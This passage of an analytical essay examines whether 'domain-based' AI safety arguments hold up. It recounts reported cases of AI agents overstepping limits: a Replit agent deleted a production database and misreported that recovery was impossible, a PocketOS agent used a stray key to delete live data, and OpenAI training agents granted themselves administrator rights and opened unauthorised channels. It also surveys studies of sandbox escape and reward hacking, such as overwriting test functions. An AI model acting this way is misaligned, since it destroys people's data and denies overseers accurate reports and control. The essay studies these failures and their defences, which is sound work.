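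Network rules leave a similar gap. Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) points out that permission to connect to a destination covers more than the one operation a company expects the agent to carry out there. A rule that lets an agent contact a hosting service to read its logs may also let it tell that service to delete a server.

### Replit's production database

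Replit sells a coding agent that builds and runs software for people who may not be programmers. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was testing it in what NDTV describes as a 12-day experiment. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody changes the software. SFist (2025) reports that he had also told the agent to always show proposed changes before making them. On 18 July he posted that the agent had deleted the entire database.

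Lemkin believed that the agent could change nothing without showing him first, but the freeze and the order to show changes were only instructions. The agent's access still let it delete live data from a development session. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged that an agent working in development had deleted data from the production database, which holds a live application's real records. He called this "unacceptable" and said it should never be possible.

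The agent then told Lemkin that it had destroyed all versions of the database and that a rollback (restoring an earlier state) was impossible. Lemkin did get the data back, but accounts differ on how. In a post reproduced by LatestLY, he wrote that the agent was wrong and the rollback had worked, while Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data manually. Masad said users could restore a whole project with one click.

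The Stack treats the incident largely as a social-media storm, made worse because Lemkin accepted the agent's claim about rollback. That is fair with regard to the permanent damage. But users who rely on an agent to explain a system also rely on it to tell them what can be recovered, and a user who believed the claim might have stopped looking for a backup.

### PocketOS

The PocketOS incident of 24 April 2026 is better documented, because both PocketOS and its hosting company, Railway, published accounts. PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use for bookings, payments and tracking vehicles. Its founder, Crane, says in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was the coding program Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing a routine task in the *staging* environment, a copy of the system used for testing, when it found a credential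 that did not match. It tried to fix this by deleting a *volume*, a unit of storage at Railway.

The agent needed a key and found one in a file unrelated to the task. It then sent Railway a single web request to delete the volume, which turned out to hold the production database. The deletion took nine seconds. The request identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits, so a request to delete test data would have looked almost the same.

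Crane had created the key to add and remove web addresses and did not know that it could do anything else. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that the key gave access to everything in the customer's account. The two disagree about whether Crane could have created a more limited key. Crane says every Railway key had full powers. Abdelwahab says Railway already offered keys limited to one workspace, project or environment, but admits that its process for creating keys didn't make the choice obvious.

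Part of this disagreement is about what counts as a limit. The keys Abdelwahab lists restrict where the holder can act, but Crane also wanted them to restrict which operations the holder can perform. Abdelwahab mentions detailed permissions only for outside applications that a user logs into through Railway. A key limited to staging would have protected the production database. But if the web addresses belonged to the live site, Crane would have needed a production key, and even the narrowest of those might have permitted the deletion.

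When the volume disappeared, its backups unexpectedly seemed to have gone too, although Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes its backups. PocketOS went back to a three-month-old copy. Crane spent the next day helping rental firms reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails, while their customers arrived to collect cars. Railway later recovered all the data. Abdelwahab says Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site, and that the deletion had only made the ordinary backups look unavailable.

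Railway already had a safeguard that could have prevented most of this. Anyone who deleted a volume through its website had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but a deletion requested by a program took effect at once. Another customer had lost a volume on 13 April, and a Railway employee explained in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* that the grace period applied only to the website. After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended the grace period to requests from programs.

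When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and it listed the safety rules it had broken. Crane calls this a confession, but a model's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted, as Anthropic found when it revised its July report. If the explanation is accurate, the agent and Crane both wrongly assumed that actions in staging could not affect production.

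### Credentials left outside a sandbox

Anthropic has tested how often its models use credentials they were not given. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports results from more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which could be solved only by leaving the sandbox. Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5 in 39%.

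Two weeks later, Anthropic published a fuller account of what is probably the same test or a closely related one. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes routine tasks with something useful placed outside the sandbox. According to Infobae's *Anthropic puso trampas a sus agentes de IA para ver si escapan* (2026), Siren has over 1,700 scenarios built from 26 sandboxes, which range from light separation to full virtual machines. Each sandbox contains a misconfiguration or a publicly known flaw that is easy to find, so the test measures willingness to escape more than skill. The item placed outside may be a file, a credential or an imitation of an internet service. A second, sealed sandbox surrounds the first.

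The prompts press the model to search thoroughly or stress urgency, but never give it permission to leave. Anthropic used AI judges to discard prompts that did. The test then measures three things: whether the model looked or tried to reach outside, whether it used the lure, and whether it used the lure in a way that no reasonable reading of the task allows. Anthropic calls the last of these *misaligned use*. Help Net Security's figures seem to correspond to the second measure:

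| Model | Used outside credentials or files | Misaligned use in Siren |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% | 25.8% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% | 12.7% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | 0.6–1.6% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 0.6–1.6% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% | 0.6–1.6% |

If the two columns are comparable, about two-thirds of Mythos 5's uses had no reasonable excuse. Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* describes a typical case, in which the agent reads a credential outside the sandbox and runs a command with it, convinced that the task allows this. The PocketOS agent did much the same with the key it found.

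The newer models still looked or tried to reach outside in 21% to 32% of scenarios, so they differ from Mythos 5 mainly in what they do with what they find. The larger figure matters more for a domain-based safety argument, because the second premise is false as soon as a model can get out. Such behaviour also occurs outside Siren. During external testing of Mythos 5.1, a partner saw the model exploit a sandbox flaw to read files beyond its environment, which Anthropic rated as low severity.

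These rates don't estimate how often models do this in ordinary use, because the scenarios are more tempting than most real work and the models ran without the safeguards of released products. The models may also have behaved better because they suspected a test. Clubic reports that the four newest models raised this suspicion in 43% to 67% of scenarios, compared with 29% and 36% for the two older ones. Anthropic cannot tell whether the suspicion caused the restraint or training produced both. It attributes some of the improvement to training against crossing boundaries, but says this does not fully explain Mythos 5.2's result.

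### Least privilege

*Least privilege* is the principle of giving a program only the access its task requires. In the earlier formula, this means shrinking each $P_k$ until it is close to $D$. The limit holds whatever the model tries, because the service rejects requests that exceed it. Written rules don't block requests. Both Cursor and PocketOS had given Crane's agent rules against destructive commands, and the agent broke them.

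Rules lower the rate of bad behaviour. O'Rahilly and Kaviani added a description of the sandbox and six rules to the model's standing instructions, including not to use credentials unrelated to the task and to stop and report when something is missing. Attempts to reach outside the sandbox fell by 68% to 96%. For the newest models they fell to about 2% of scenarios or less, but Mythos 5 still reached outside in nearly a quarter. According to Exame, Anthropic states in its documentation for managed agents that a model's behaviour is not a security control.

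Least privilege makes an agent less useful whenever the designer fails to foresee what a task needs. If a task requires ten permissions and the designer has an independent 95% chance of including each one, the agent can finish only $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%, of such tasks without asking for more. This makes it tempting to give the agent a broad key at the start, which Railway's process for creating keys made easy.

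Anthropic's documentation warns that an agent may also try another route after meeting a block, and the PocketOS agent went looking for a key after its credential failed. Limiting the credential an agent receives does little if a more powerful one is in a nearby file. The designer has to remove stray keys from $K$ as well, or use keys that expire quickly. Abdelwahab recommends connecting agents through a Railway service that issues short-lived keys, stores none of them on disk and offers a fixed list of tools.

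The fixed list restricts only agents that have no other way to reach Railway, so Abdelwahab's claim that it makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is too strong. He explains that the PocketOS agent bypassed Railway's safer tools by sending its request directly.

An agent that meets an obstacle may also need an acceptable alternative to bypassing it. When O'Rahilly and Kaviani gave models a tool for reporting flaws in the sandbox, attempts to reach outside it fell by 7 to 33 percentage points. With a second tool that showed whether another model had already reported the flaw, the newest models reached outside in 1.1% to 10% of scenarios. These tools take little effort to add, but somebody has to read the reports.

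### Separate credentials for testing and production

After Lemkin's loss, Replit began automatically separating development databases from production ones, which Masad said would prevent such deletions "categorically". His claim is justified for an agent whose only credentials are for the development database, because none of its commands can reach the live records. The separation doesn't block other routes to those records, such as an access key for the company that hosts them.

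PocketOS had a separate staging environment but not separate credentials, so the boundary was only a way of organising work, and Railway did not enforce it. A designer can test the boundary by trying to read something harmless in production with each credential available in staging. If any attempt succeeds, the separation has failed. This test takes far less effort than watching thousands of agent runs for a rare deletion.

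Separating staging from production makes agents less useful for finding faults that appear only with real data. A booking system might fail on one customer's unusual record that is missing from the test copy. Copying live data into staging would help the agent find the fault but would also expose private information. A person or another program still needs production credentials to release the finished change, so the separation moves the risky step to a point where a person can inspect it.

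### Approval and delay

Lemkin wanted to see every change before the agent made it, but nothing in the software enforced this. Replit responded by developing a planning-only mode, in which the agent can discuss changes without making any. Software that enforces approval can also have bugs. Crane cites a case from December 2025 in which a Cursor agent kept running commands after the user told it to run nothing. A member of Cursor's team acknowledged a critical bug in the feature that should have stopped the agent.

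Even when approval works as designed, people tire of it. Exame reports that Anthropic thinks constant requests tire users, who then pay less attention to what they approve. If an agent asks 100 times a day and one request in 1,000 is harmful, its user sees a harmful one about every ten days, after approving roughly 999 others. Users also need to understand each request. A user shown the PocketOS command would have seen that it deleted a volume, but not that the volume was live or that its backups would disappear from view.

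One way to reduce the number of approval requests is to let the agent act freely within enforced limits on files and network connections, and ask only when it needs to go beyond them. Another is to have software check each command before it runs, as Anthropic's coding product, Claude Code, does in *auto mode*. Cross reports that auto mode blocked 96% to 100% of misaligned uses when Anthropic replayed recorded cases. O'Rahilly and Kaviani also used Siren to tune auto mode, so it may do worse on cases unlike those in the test. The success rate also doesn't measure how many legitimate commands auto mode blocks, which affects how much it hinders legitimate work.

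*Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026) reports that with the written rules, the reporting tools and auto mode together, misaligned use fell to 0% for five models and 0.1% for Mythos 5. If a model had no cases of misaligned use in 1,700 independent scenarios, the 95% upper confidence bound on its true rate in such scenarios would be about 0.18%. 杨 adds that Anthropic does not regard these measures as a substitute for configuring the sandbox correctly and fixing its flaws.

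Crane wants services to require a confirmation step that no agent can complete, such as replying to a text message, before they carry out destructive operations. This would probably have saved the PocketOS database. It would also interrupt the automatic scripts that many companies use to release software, which Abdelwahab says rely on Railway carrying out requests immediately. Railway's 48-hour delay lets these scripts continue while giving the owner time to undo a deletion. But the owner has to notice in time, and the delay can't reverse other kinds of harm, such as an agent sending a customer list to an outside address.

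## Why training and hard tasks lead systems to the gaps

The key that let an agent delete PocketOS's database was in a file that had nothing to do with the task, and an agent could do the same job many times without opening it. But developers run the same model over and over, first in training and then for customers, so somebody's run eventually finds even a gap that almost every run misses. Suppose each run has a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding a certain gap. The chance that at least one of 100,000 independent runs finds it is

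$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{100{,}000}\right)^{100{,}000}\approx 1-e^{-1}\approx 63\%.$$

With a million runs, the chance is over 99.99%.

Real runs are not fully independent, because copies of one model tend to try the same things. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that the model can find the gap at all, and that if it can, each run has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding it. The average rate is still 1 in 100,000, but the chance that at least one of 100,000 runs finds the gap drops to about 10%. Runs also stop being independent when agents share discoveries, as they did on OpenAI's message board. This is more dangerous, because other runs can then use what one run found. Training has a similar effect, since a rewarded discovery changes the model used in every later run.

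### How a reward turns one discovery into a habit

In a common training method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model attempts the same task several times and the training program compares the results. If attempt $i$ earns reward $r_i$, its *advantage* is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ is the average reward in the group and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. Training makes the choices in an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, in proportion to its size. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and $k$ of $G$ attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of $\sqrt{(G-k)/k}$. In a group of 16, this is 1 when half the attempts succeed and about 3.9 when only one does. When they all fail, the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the task.

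Every honest attempt at an impossible task fails, so the model can learn only from an attempt that gets round the task. A lone success of this kind has the largest possible advantage. Developers can't simply remove this effect, because it also lets a model learn from a rare honest solution. How quickly a habit forms depends on the training settings. For instance, if each rewarded success doubled the odds of the behaviour, 17 successes would raise those odds from 1 in 100,000 to better than even.

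In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) tested what happens when models rarely earn reward honestly. They trained two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, to solve programming puzzles, with a reward of 0.5 for code that compiled and 3 more for passing every test. The models could also overwrite the function that ran the tests, although no prompt suggested it. In the first ten or so training steps, the models did this in many attempts but failed, because they added checks that their own code could not pass. They then went back to solving the puzzles, with little success on the harder ones. From about step 25, they overwrote the function again, now with lines that only printed a message, and this soon became their main strategy.

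When Wu and Tang used easier puzzles, Phi kept solving them honestly, while Llama, which solved fewer, still returned to overwriting the tests. They also limited how many correct solutions could count towards each training step. The lower the limit, the sooner both models returned to overwriting. Because the gap stayed the same throughout, this is good causal evidence that models move towards a gap when honest solutions bring them little reward. But Wu and Tang opened the gap on purpose, so their experiment doesn't show how common such gaps are.

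Training can also teach a system a trick that earns no more reward than doing the task as intended. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) converts AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small grid puzzles from 2017, into text for language models. In some puzzles, the agent receives a visible reward while a hidden score measures what the researchers want. In Boat Race, the agent is supposed to complete laps of a track and earns points for entering arrow tiles in the right direction, but it can also earn points by stepping on and off a single tile.

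Çağatan and Zhao used GRPO to train four sizes of the language model Qwen2.5. Before training, all four scored near the bottom on both visible reward and the hidden score. Afterwards, the two largest earned about 22 points of visible reward in Boat Race by stepping back and forth, but their hidden scores were near 0. In another puzzle, Absent Supervisor, a shortcut crosses a tile that carries a visible penalty only when a supervisor is present. The largest model earned about 40 points of visible reward in this puzzle, but only about 25 on the hidden score.

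Several standard remedies did not help, including giving credit for individual moves, prompting the model to explore, and letting it see more of its past moves. Çağatan and Zhao blame a lack of exploration, saying the models are competent enough from the start to head for the nearest reward and so never try the alternatives. In Boat Race, however, exploring would hardly have helped. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, completed laps without any training on the puzzle and earned about 24 points of visible reward, so the smaller models would have gained almost no reward by switching to laps.

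The prompts did not state the goal, so some of these failures may be misunderstandings. When the researchers told another Qwen3 model to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9 to 22, though Qwen3-235B-Thinking had reached 48 without the hint. Good scores could also be accidental. In a puzzle about accepting shutdown, Qwen3-235B-Thinking walked into the tile that switches it off because it mistook the tile for an item to collect. None of the tricks in the study leaves the designers' domain, since every move is on their list. The study is therefore evidence about how training entrenches a habit, but not about how often the habit leads outside the domain.

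### OpenAI's review of its training runs

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI reviewed the reasoning and actions in millions of earlier runs. During part of one training run that contributed to its research model, agents increasingly probed the surrounding infrastructure for things outside their task. Agents also cheated more often as training went on, mostly by finding answers on public websites or in version history.

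One agent had to publish a post on a social media site running on a local machine, with an "updated" time of noon on 22 April 2025. The interface had no setting for the time. The agent explored the machine and found that its browser ran with administrator rights. It used the browser to change the settings that control who can act as administrator, gave itself administrator rights, and altered the time through a running process. The task had nothing to do with security, but the agent received a positive reward for doing this.

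Another agent had to recreate a software library by sending inputs to a hidden copy and observing the outputs. It found a flaw that let it write files into the environment where the hidden copy was stored, used the flaw to access that copy, and submitted an exact duplicate. Training reinforced this behavior too.

Probing was especially common when tools or internet access were missing or faulty. OpenAI tries to repair such tasks, but says the scale of training makes it hard to ensure that every task can be solved as intended. If its training method compares attempts at the same task, as GRPO does, it would have given the most weight to agents' workarounds on these broken tasks.

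Faulty tasks may not explain everything the agents learned. OpenAI trains models to divide work among several agents using an official communication tool. In rare cases during training, agents improvised channels when the tool was switched off. In the run OpenAI examined, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but more serious cases, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply. OpenAI believes the agents first generalised this behaviour from their legitimate training in teamwork, and that rewards then reinforced it.

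A model that gets better at using computers will also find more gaps, so the rise in probing that the review reports during one run could reflect greater skill as well as a stronger tendency to look. OpenAI's individual cases show that training rewarded out-of-bounds actions, but not how much of the rise those rewards caused.

### Hard and impossible tasks

In OpenAI's tests, no model has solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These make up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely as a solved one to come up there. Some of the 198 may be very hard rather than impossible. But Wijk and colleagues also found that the agents that began looking for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks, in which nobody could break into the program through the specified flaw.

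OpenAI allowed some agents to reason for far longer than its products do. The longer an agent could work, the more likely it was to probe its sandbox and eventually join the board. An agent can stop once it has the flag, but if its task is impossible, it may continue until its budget runs out, which gives it more time to come across a gap.

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes another case, in a hacking test that AISI had accidentally made impossible. The model wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's testing infrastructure, which set off a security alert. AISI says the attempt could have succeeded against less secure infrastructure.

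Difficulty also matters when an honest solution exists. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on four kinds of work: processing data, tracing faults in server logs, speeding up programs and reconstructing missing records. Each had six steps. The agent had a command line and Python but no internet access, and had to finish within 15 minutes. Thaman left scoring scripts and data about the task where the agent could read them, as is common practice, but did not plant shortcuts. A program then checked the log of the agent's commands and file access for shortcuts. In one run, OpenAI's o3 had to extract identifiers from a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight tool calls. It found a file that already listed them and copied it in two calls.

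Every step also has a harder version with the same shortcuts but more data, decoys or tighter limits. A successful honest solution takes a median of 23 tool calls, compared with 12 for the standard version. All 13 models took shortcuts more often on the harder versions, including these six:

| Model | Shortcuts, standard tasks | Shortcuts, harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
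| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The increases for the two Claude models are too small to be significant on their own. Some of the overall rise may come from the harder tasks being longer, since an agent that makes twice as many tool calls has about twice as many chances to open the wrong file. Length could explain the figures for o3 and R1-Zero, which less than doubled, but not those for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, which rose more than fourfold.

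Thaman also linked tasks into chains, in which each step depends on the results of the previous one. Shortcuts became much more common when a chain reached its fifth step, the first one the agent could not check. Hiding the tests to prevent cheating may therefore also make honest work less certain to succeed.

### The same gaps, different models

DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero started from the same base model. V3's later training relied mainly on imitating examples, while R1-Zero's consisted of reinforcement learning. On the standard tasks, V3 took shortcuts in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero in 13.9%. The gap was 12 to 15 percentage points in each of the four kinds of work. Thaman cautions that the comparison does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the two models' later training also differed in other ways. Reinforcement learning does not necessarily lead to shortcuts,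 since the Claude 4.5 models also went through it, as part of broader training for safety and helpfulness, and took none on the standard tasks.

One model may take more shortcuts than another because it is better at finding gaps or because it is more willing to use them. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* separates the two explanations. The research group trained two open models, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B, on examples of exploits and then tested them on 13 new kinds. When the prompt asked for exploits, both models found about 35% of them. When it did not, GPT-OSS still used exploits in about 25% of cases and Qwen in under 5%. The models were about equally able to find the gaps, so skill cannot explain this difference.

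Commercial models differ even more widely. In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched a public tracker that includes a test of reward hacking. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that each model goes through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one, an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using. The rates of reward hacking included:

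| Model | Rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 models | 8.0–19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6–44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself, but it also sells private ones to AI developers. The margins of error are wide, and Opus 5.5's true rate probably lies between 1.2% and 7.8%, but sampling error can't explain the nearly 80-fold range. The gaps alone can't explain it either, because all the models had the same gaps available.

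Cheating rates also vary between tests, so a model has no single rate that holds in every environment. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that on CheatBench, a test from the non-profit Center for AI Safety, Opus 5.5 had the lowest rate at 11% and Grok the highest at 78%. The differences were much smaller in AISI's hacking tests. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7, each over 475 runs. AISI found no clear trend with capability and concluded that training methods strongly shape the behaviour.

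### Faulty environments or learned dispositions

One explanation for these results blames faulty environments, and another blames dispositions that models learn in training. The two can be compared by splitting the chance that an agent uses a gap into three parts:

$$P(\text{gap exists})\times P(\text{finds it}\mid\text{exists})\times P(\text{uses it}\mid\text{finds it}).$$

The environment determines the first part. The second depends on the agent's skill, how much time it has and how hard it searches, and the third depends on its willingness. The agent's disposition affects the third part and some of the second.

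The argument for blaming faulty environments is that designers keep making the same mistakes and that fixing them works. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, studied past reward hacks and found eight recurring kinds of flaw in agent benchmarks. They built BenchJack, a program that uses coding agents to search benchmarks for such flaws. Thaman also tested a hardened version of the tasks, with stricter checks, protected scoring files and fewer readable files. Shortcuts fell from 6.5% to 0.8% of cases. The share of tasks completed correctly barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%, so the shortcuts had not been necessary for most of the work.

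However, removing an opportunity does not stop systems from looking for one, and the agents in Gui's stripped-down container still searched for answers that were no longer there. Faulty environments also cannot explain why two models behave so differently in the same environment, as DeepSeek's and EleutherAI's pairs did.

The explanations are compatible, because a faulty training environment can create a disposition that the model then carries into other environments. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan as saying that reward hacking is "often learned in training". *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* supports this with an experiment in which models trained on reward hacks that did only minor harm successfully hacked tasks involving serious harm 78% of the time, up from 28%. All the tasks were artificial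 and similar in structure, so the effect may be weaker between very different environments.

If this account is right, a gap in a training environment matters more than the same gap in a test, because it can change the model's later behaviour everywhere. Closing the gap afterwards doesn't undo what the model has learned. Anthropic seems to have acted on this concern. According to the commentary *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, it paused its riskiest reinforcement learning because of what its models were learning from the training data. Developers also can't penalise every search for a shortcut because, as OpenAI notes, they often want an intelligent agent to find one.

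How often systems reward hack also depends on their instructions. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reproduces results from METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). On one task, the rate of reward hacking was 80% with the original prompt. It was still 80% when "Please do not cheat" was added, and 95% when the prompt asked for only the methods the designer probably intended.

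By contrast, the product software and standing instructions that OpenAI tried with ExploitGym could cut attacks on infrastructure more than 100-fold. OpenAI's report attributes this set-up to ChatGPT in one place and to its coding product, Codex, in another. The two results don't conflict, because the models were newer and a full set of instructions and product software is a much larger change than one added sentence. But research models don't get this benefit during testing, because OpenAI gives them shorter, more generic instructions.

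## Whether domain-based arguments can account for the failures

Domain-based safety arguments rely on an AI system having a limited interface, limited competence and a limited objective. The main failures are stronger evidence against some of these limits than others.

| Case | Closure failure | Did the system seek the exit? | Counts against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sims's twitching swimmers | Wrong rule | No, the search selected it | Objective limits |
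| Thompson's circuit | Hidden state | No, the search selected it | Interface limits, weakly, because Thompson had lifted the design rules |
| Layzell's radio circuits | Hidden state | No, the search selected it | Interface and objective limits |
| Kernels that beat the timer | Wrong rule | Unclear | Objective limits |
| Django fix copied from Git | Hidden state | Unclear, the command was routine | Interface and objective limits |
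| o1-preview's edited chessboard | Missing action | Yes | Interface and objective limits |
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | Missing action, outside effect | Yes | Interface and objective limits |
| ROME | Missing action, outside effect | Unclear | Interface limits |
| Anthropic's hacking tests | Missing action, outside effect | Mostly no, the models took real targets for part of the exercise | Interface limits |
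| PocketOS deletion | Missing action | It looked for a key, but apparently did not mean to touch live data | Interface limits |

### How each limit fared

Interface limits appear in most rows, always because the real interface was wider than the designer's list. OpenAI meant to give its agents a supply of packages, but the package service also gave them a message board and a route to the internet. This pattern is partly true by definition, since a system can only act through channels that exist. The limits held where the real interface matched the list. The agents in Gui's container found no way out, and OpenAI's outbound rules blocked the agent that tried to connect directly on 9 July. Narrow interfaces can therefore still be useful, but the failures show that designers, even security professionals, often don't know which interface they have built.

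An interface can also expose a system to information that nobody listed. In April 2026 AISI described putting OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on AISI's research platform. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred who was operating it and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research. A designer who relies on a system not knowing where it is therefore needs to list everything the system can read, as well as everything it can contact.

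None of these cases tests an interface as narrow as Karnofsky's tool, where a person reads each output before anything happens. The closest case is the programmer's refusal of Mythos 5's malicious code, but one refusal is little evidence of how reliable a human reader would be.

Competence limits are harder to judge. The language models in the table are general systems, and nobody had restricted their skills in the way that Drexler or Mateusz propose, so their behaviour does not test this version of the argument. Two narrow systems, Thompson's circuit and Ha and Schmidhuber's Doom controller, offer some evidence. Both were tiny, yet both came to depend on effects that their designers had left out, so narrow competence does not keep a system inside its domain. It did limit the damage, since neither system harmed anything, and the competence version of the argument requires only this weaker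 result.

A competence limit also has to last. AISI tested filtering the training data of open-weight protein models, which anyone can download, as a safeguard. It found that the filtering was effective and selective but might not last if someone trains the model further. The limit may therefore hold for the model as released but not for a version that a determined user has altered.

Limiting a system's objective to a domain fails when something outside the domain can raise the reward. A slow kernel scores well if it makes the timer record too short a time, and a losing chess position becomes a win if the program edits the board file. In principle a designer can prevent this, as Gui did by removing the answers. But if Gui is right about where the agents learned to search, developers have to prevent it in every environment where they train a model, not only in the one where they use it.

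Penalties are an imperfect substitute for sealing the reward. In an introduction to three lectures by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, report that models sometimes respond to penalties by cheating more cleverly. Simple arithmetic explains how this can happen. Suppose cheating brings an extra reward $g$, and a detector catches it with probability $d$ and imposes a penalty $k$. Cheating pays on average whenever

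$$g > dk.$$

With $g=1$ and $k=4$, cheating that the detector catches half the time loses points, but a variant caught one time in ten still gains them. Training can then move the model towards honesty or the variant, and the score alone does not determine which.

Another weakness of objective limits is that they give a system no reason to protect anything outside its task, even though they also give it no reason to attack it. In the PocketOS case, the agent deleted the production database although doing so did nothing for its task. Turner's AI can safely be indifferent to the people in the other half of the universe only because it cannot affect them.

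### Whether every physical domain is rich

Critics of domain-based arguments explain all these failures by saying that every physically built domain is rich, because it interacts with so much else. According to Arbital, a designer who builds an agent believing that its domain is an exception violates the Omni Test, which asks whether the system would still behave well if it suddenly knew everything and could do anything. Only worst-case value alignment passes this test.

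Defenders can correctly reply that an effect is not always an option the AI can use. The pebble pulls on the Moon, but an AI could not use it to steer the Moon, so interaction alone does not make a domain unsafe. However, a more capable AI or search process can find more usable effects. Arbital sets the pebble aside because an AI could not isolate any controllable effect of it, which is a claim about the AI as much as about the Moon. Engineers would have said the same about the stray analogue effects in Thompson's chip, until a search isolated one of them in a few weeks.

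A more practical reply is that the gaps were ordinary engineering faults, such as an internet connection left open, a key with too many permissions or a fix left in version history. None of them involved exotic physics. Thaman's hardened tasks showed that repairing such faults works. This weakens the case for treating every domain as hopelessly rich, since the exits so far needed only mistakes that competent people know how to fix.

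Even if a domain-based argument can account for the failures, it does not show that people will fix them in time. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, each of which reported between 21 July and 18 September 2026 that a model had broken into another organisation's systems. Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May during a test of its hacking skills. It guessed passwords in one case and found passwords and other credentials in a public repository in the other two. Meta traced its incident to a misconfiguration in a test run by Irregular, the contractor behind Anthropic's incidents, so the list contains fewer independent mistakes than it seems to.

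Ordinary faults are also hard to avoid in large systems. If a sandbox has 20 components and each has an independent 2% chance of a serious configuration error, the chance of at least one such error is $1-0.98^{20}$, or about 33%. Capable models can help defenders find these errors before the sandboxed system does. In July 2026, AISI reported that its engineers had used frontier models to test its own research platform for misconfigurations. Such testing helps only if it is at least as thorough as the search the system will later carry out.

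Finally, defenders can point to narrow systems that have stayed inside their domains, such as AlphaFold, for which no one has reported an exit. AlphaFold shows that a system can do very valuable work inside a closed domain. But it satisfies all three limits. It takes no actions, it has learned about little besides proteins, and its developers trained it mainly by comparing its predictions with known structures, which it could not change. We therefore can't tell from its record which limit kept it inside. Thompson's circuit had an even narrower task and still left its domain, so a narrow subject alone is not enough. AlphaFold more likely stayed inside because its training never rewarded it for an effect on a physical or software environment. A developer who connected it to a laboratory and rewarded it for successful experiments would remove that protection.

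### Closure relative to a capability and a set of faults

Both sides can accept a more limited claim. Let $C$ be a level of capability, including the time and number of attempts that a system gets. Let $F$ be a list of faults, such as one wrong network rule or one flipped bit of memory. A domain is *closed relative to* $C$ and $F$ if a system within $C$ has at most a small probability $\varepsilon$ of an exit that matters, whichever fault in $F$ occurs. The total risk of such an exit is then at most

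$$\varepsilon + P(\text{capability exceeds } C) + P(\text{a fault outside } F).$$

If $\varepsilon$ is one in a million and there is a 2% chance of an unlisted fault, almost all the risk comes from the fault, so improving the proof further would be wasted effort.

Dullien's proof about the small password server has this form. Its fault model is a single bit flip outside the protected cells, which the attacker can make at any moment. The machine stores the program apart from the memory that the attacker can change, so the flip cannot rewrite the instructions. Dullien assumes that without a flip, an attacker who sends $n$ messages can do no better than guess a 32-bit password $n$ times, which succeeds with probability at most $n/2^{32}$.

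The proof shows that an attacker without the flip can imitate one who has it. In the server version that uses a plain array, one flip can change the stored data in only five ways. For example, it might alter one bit of a password. If the attacker already knew that password, they could have retrieved the secret and stored it again under the altered one. If they did not know it, they do not know the altered password either, so they have gained nothing.

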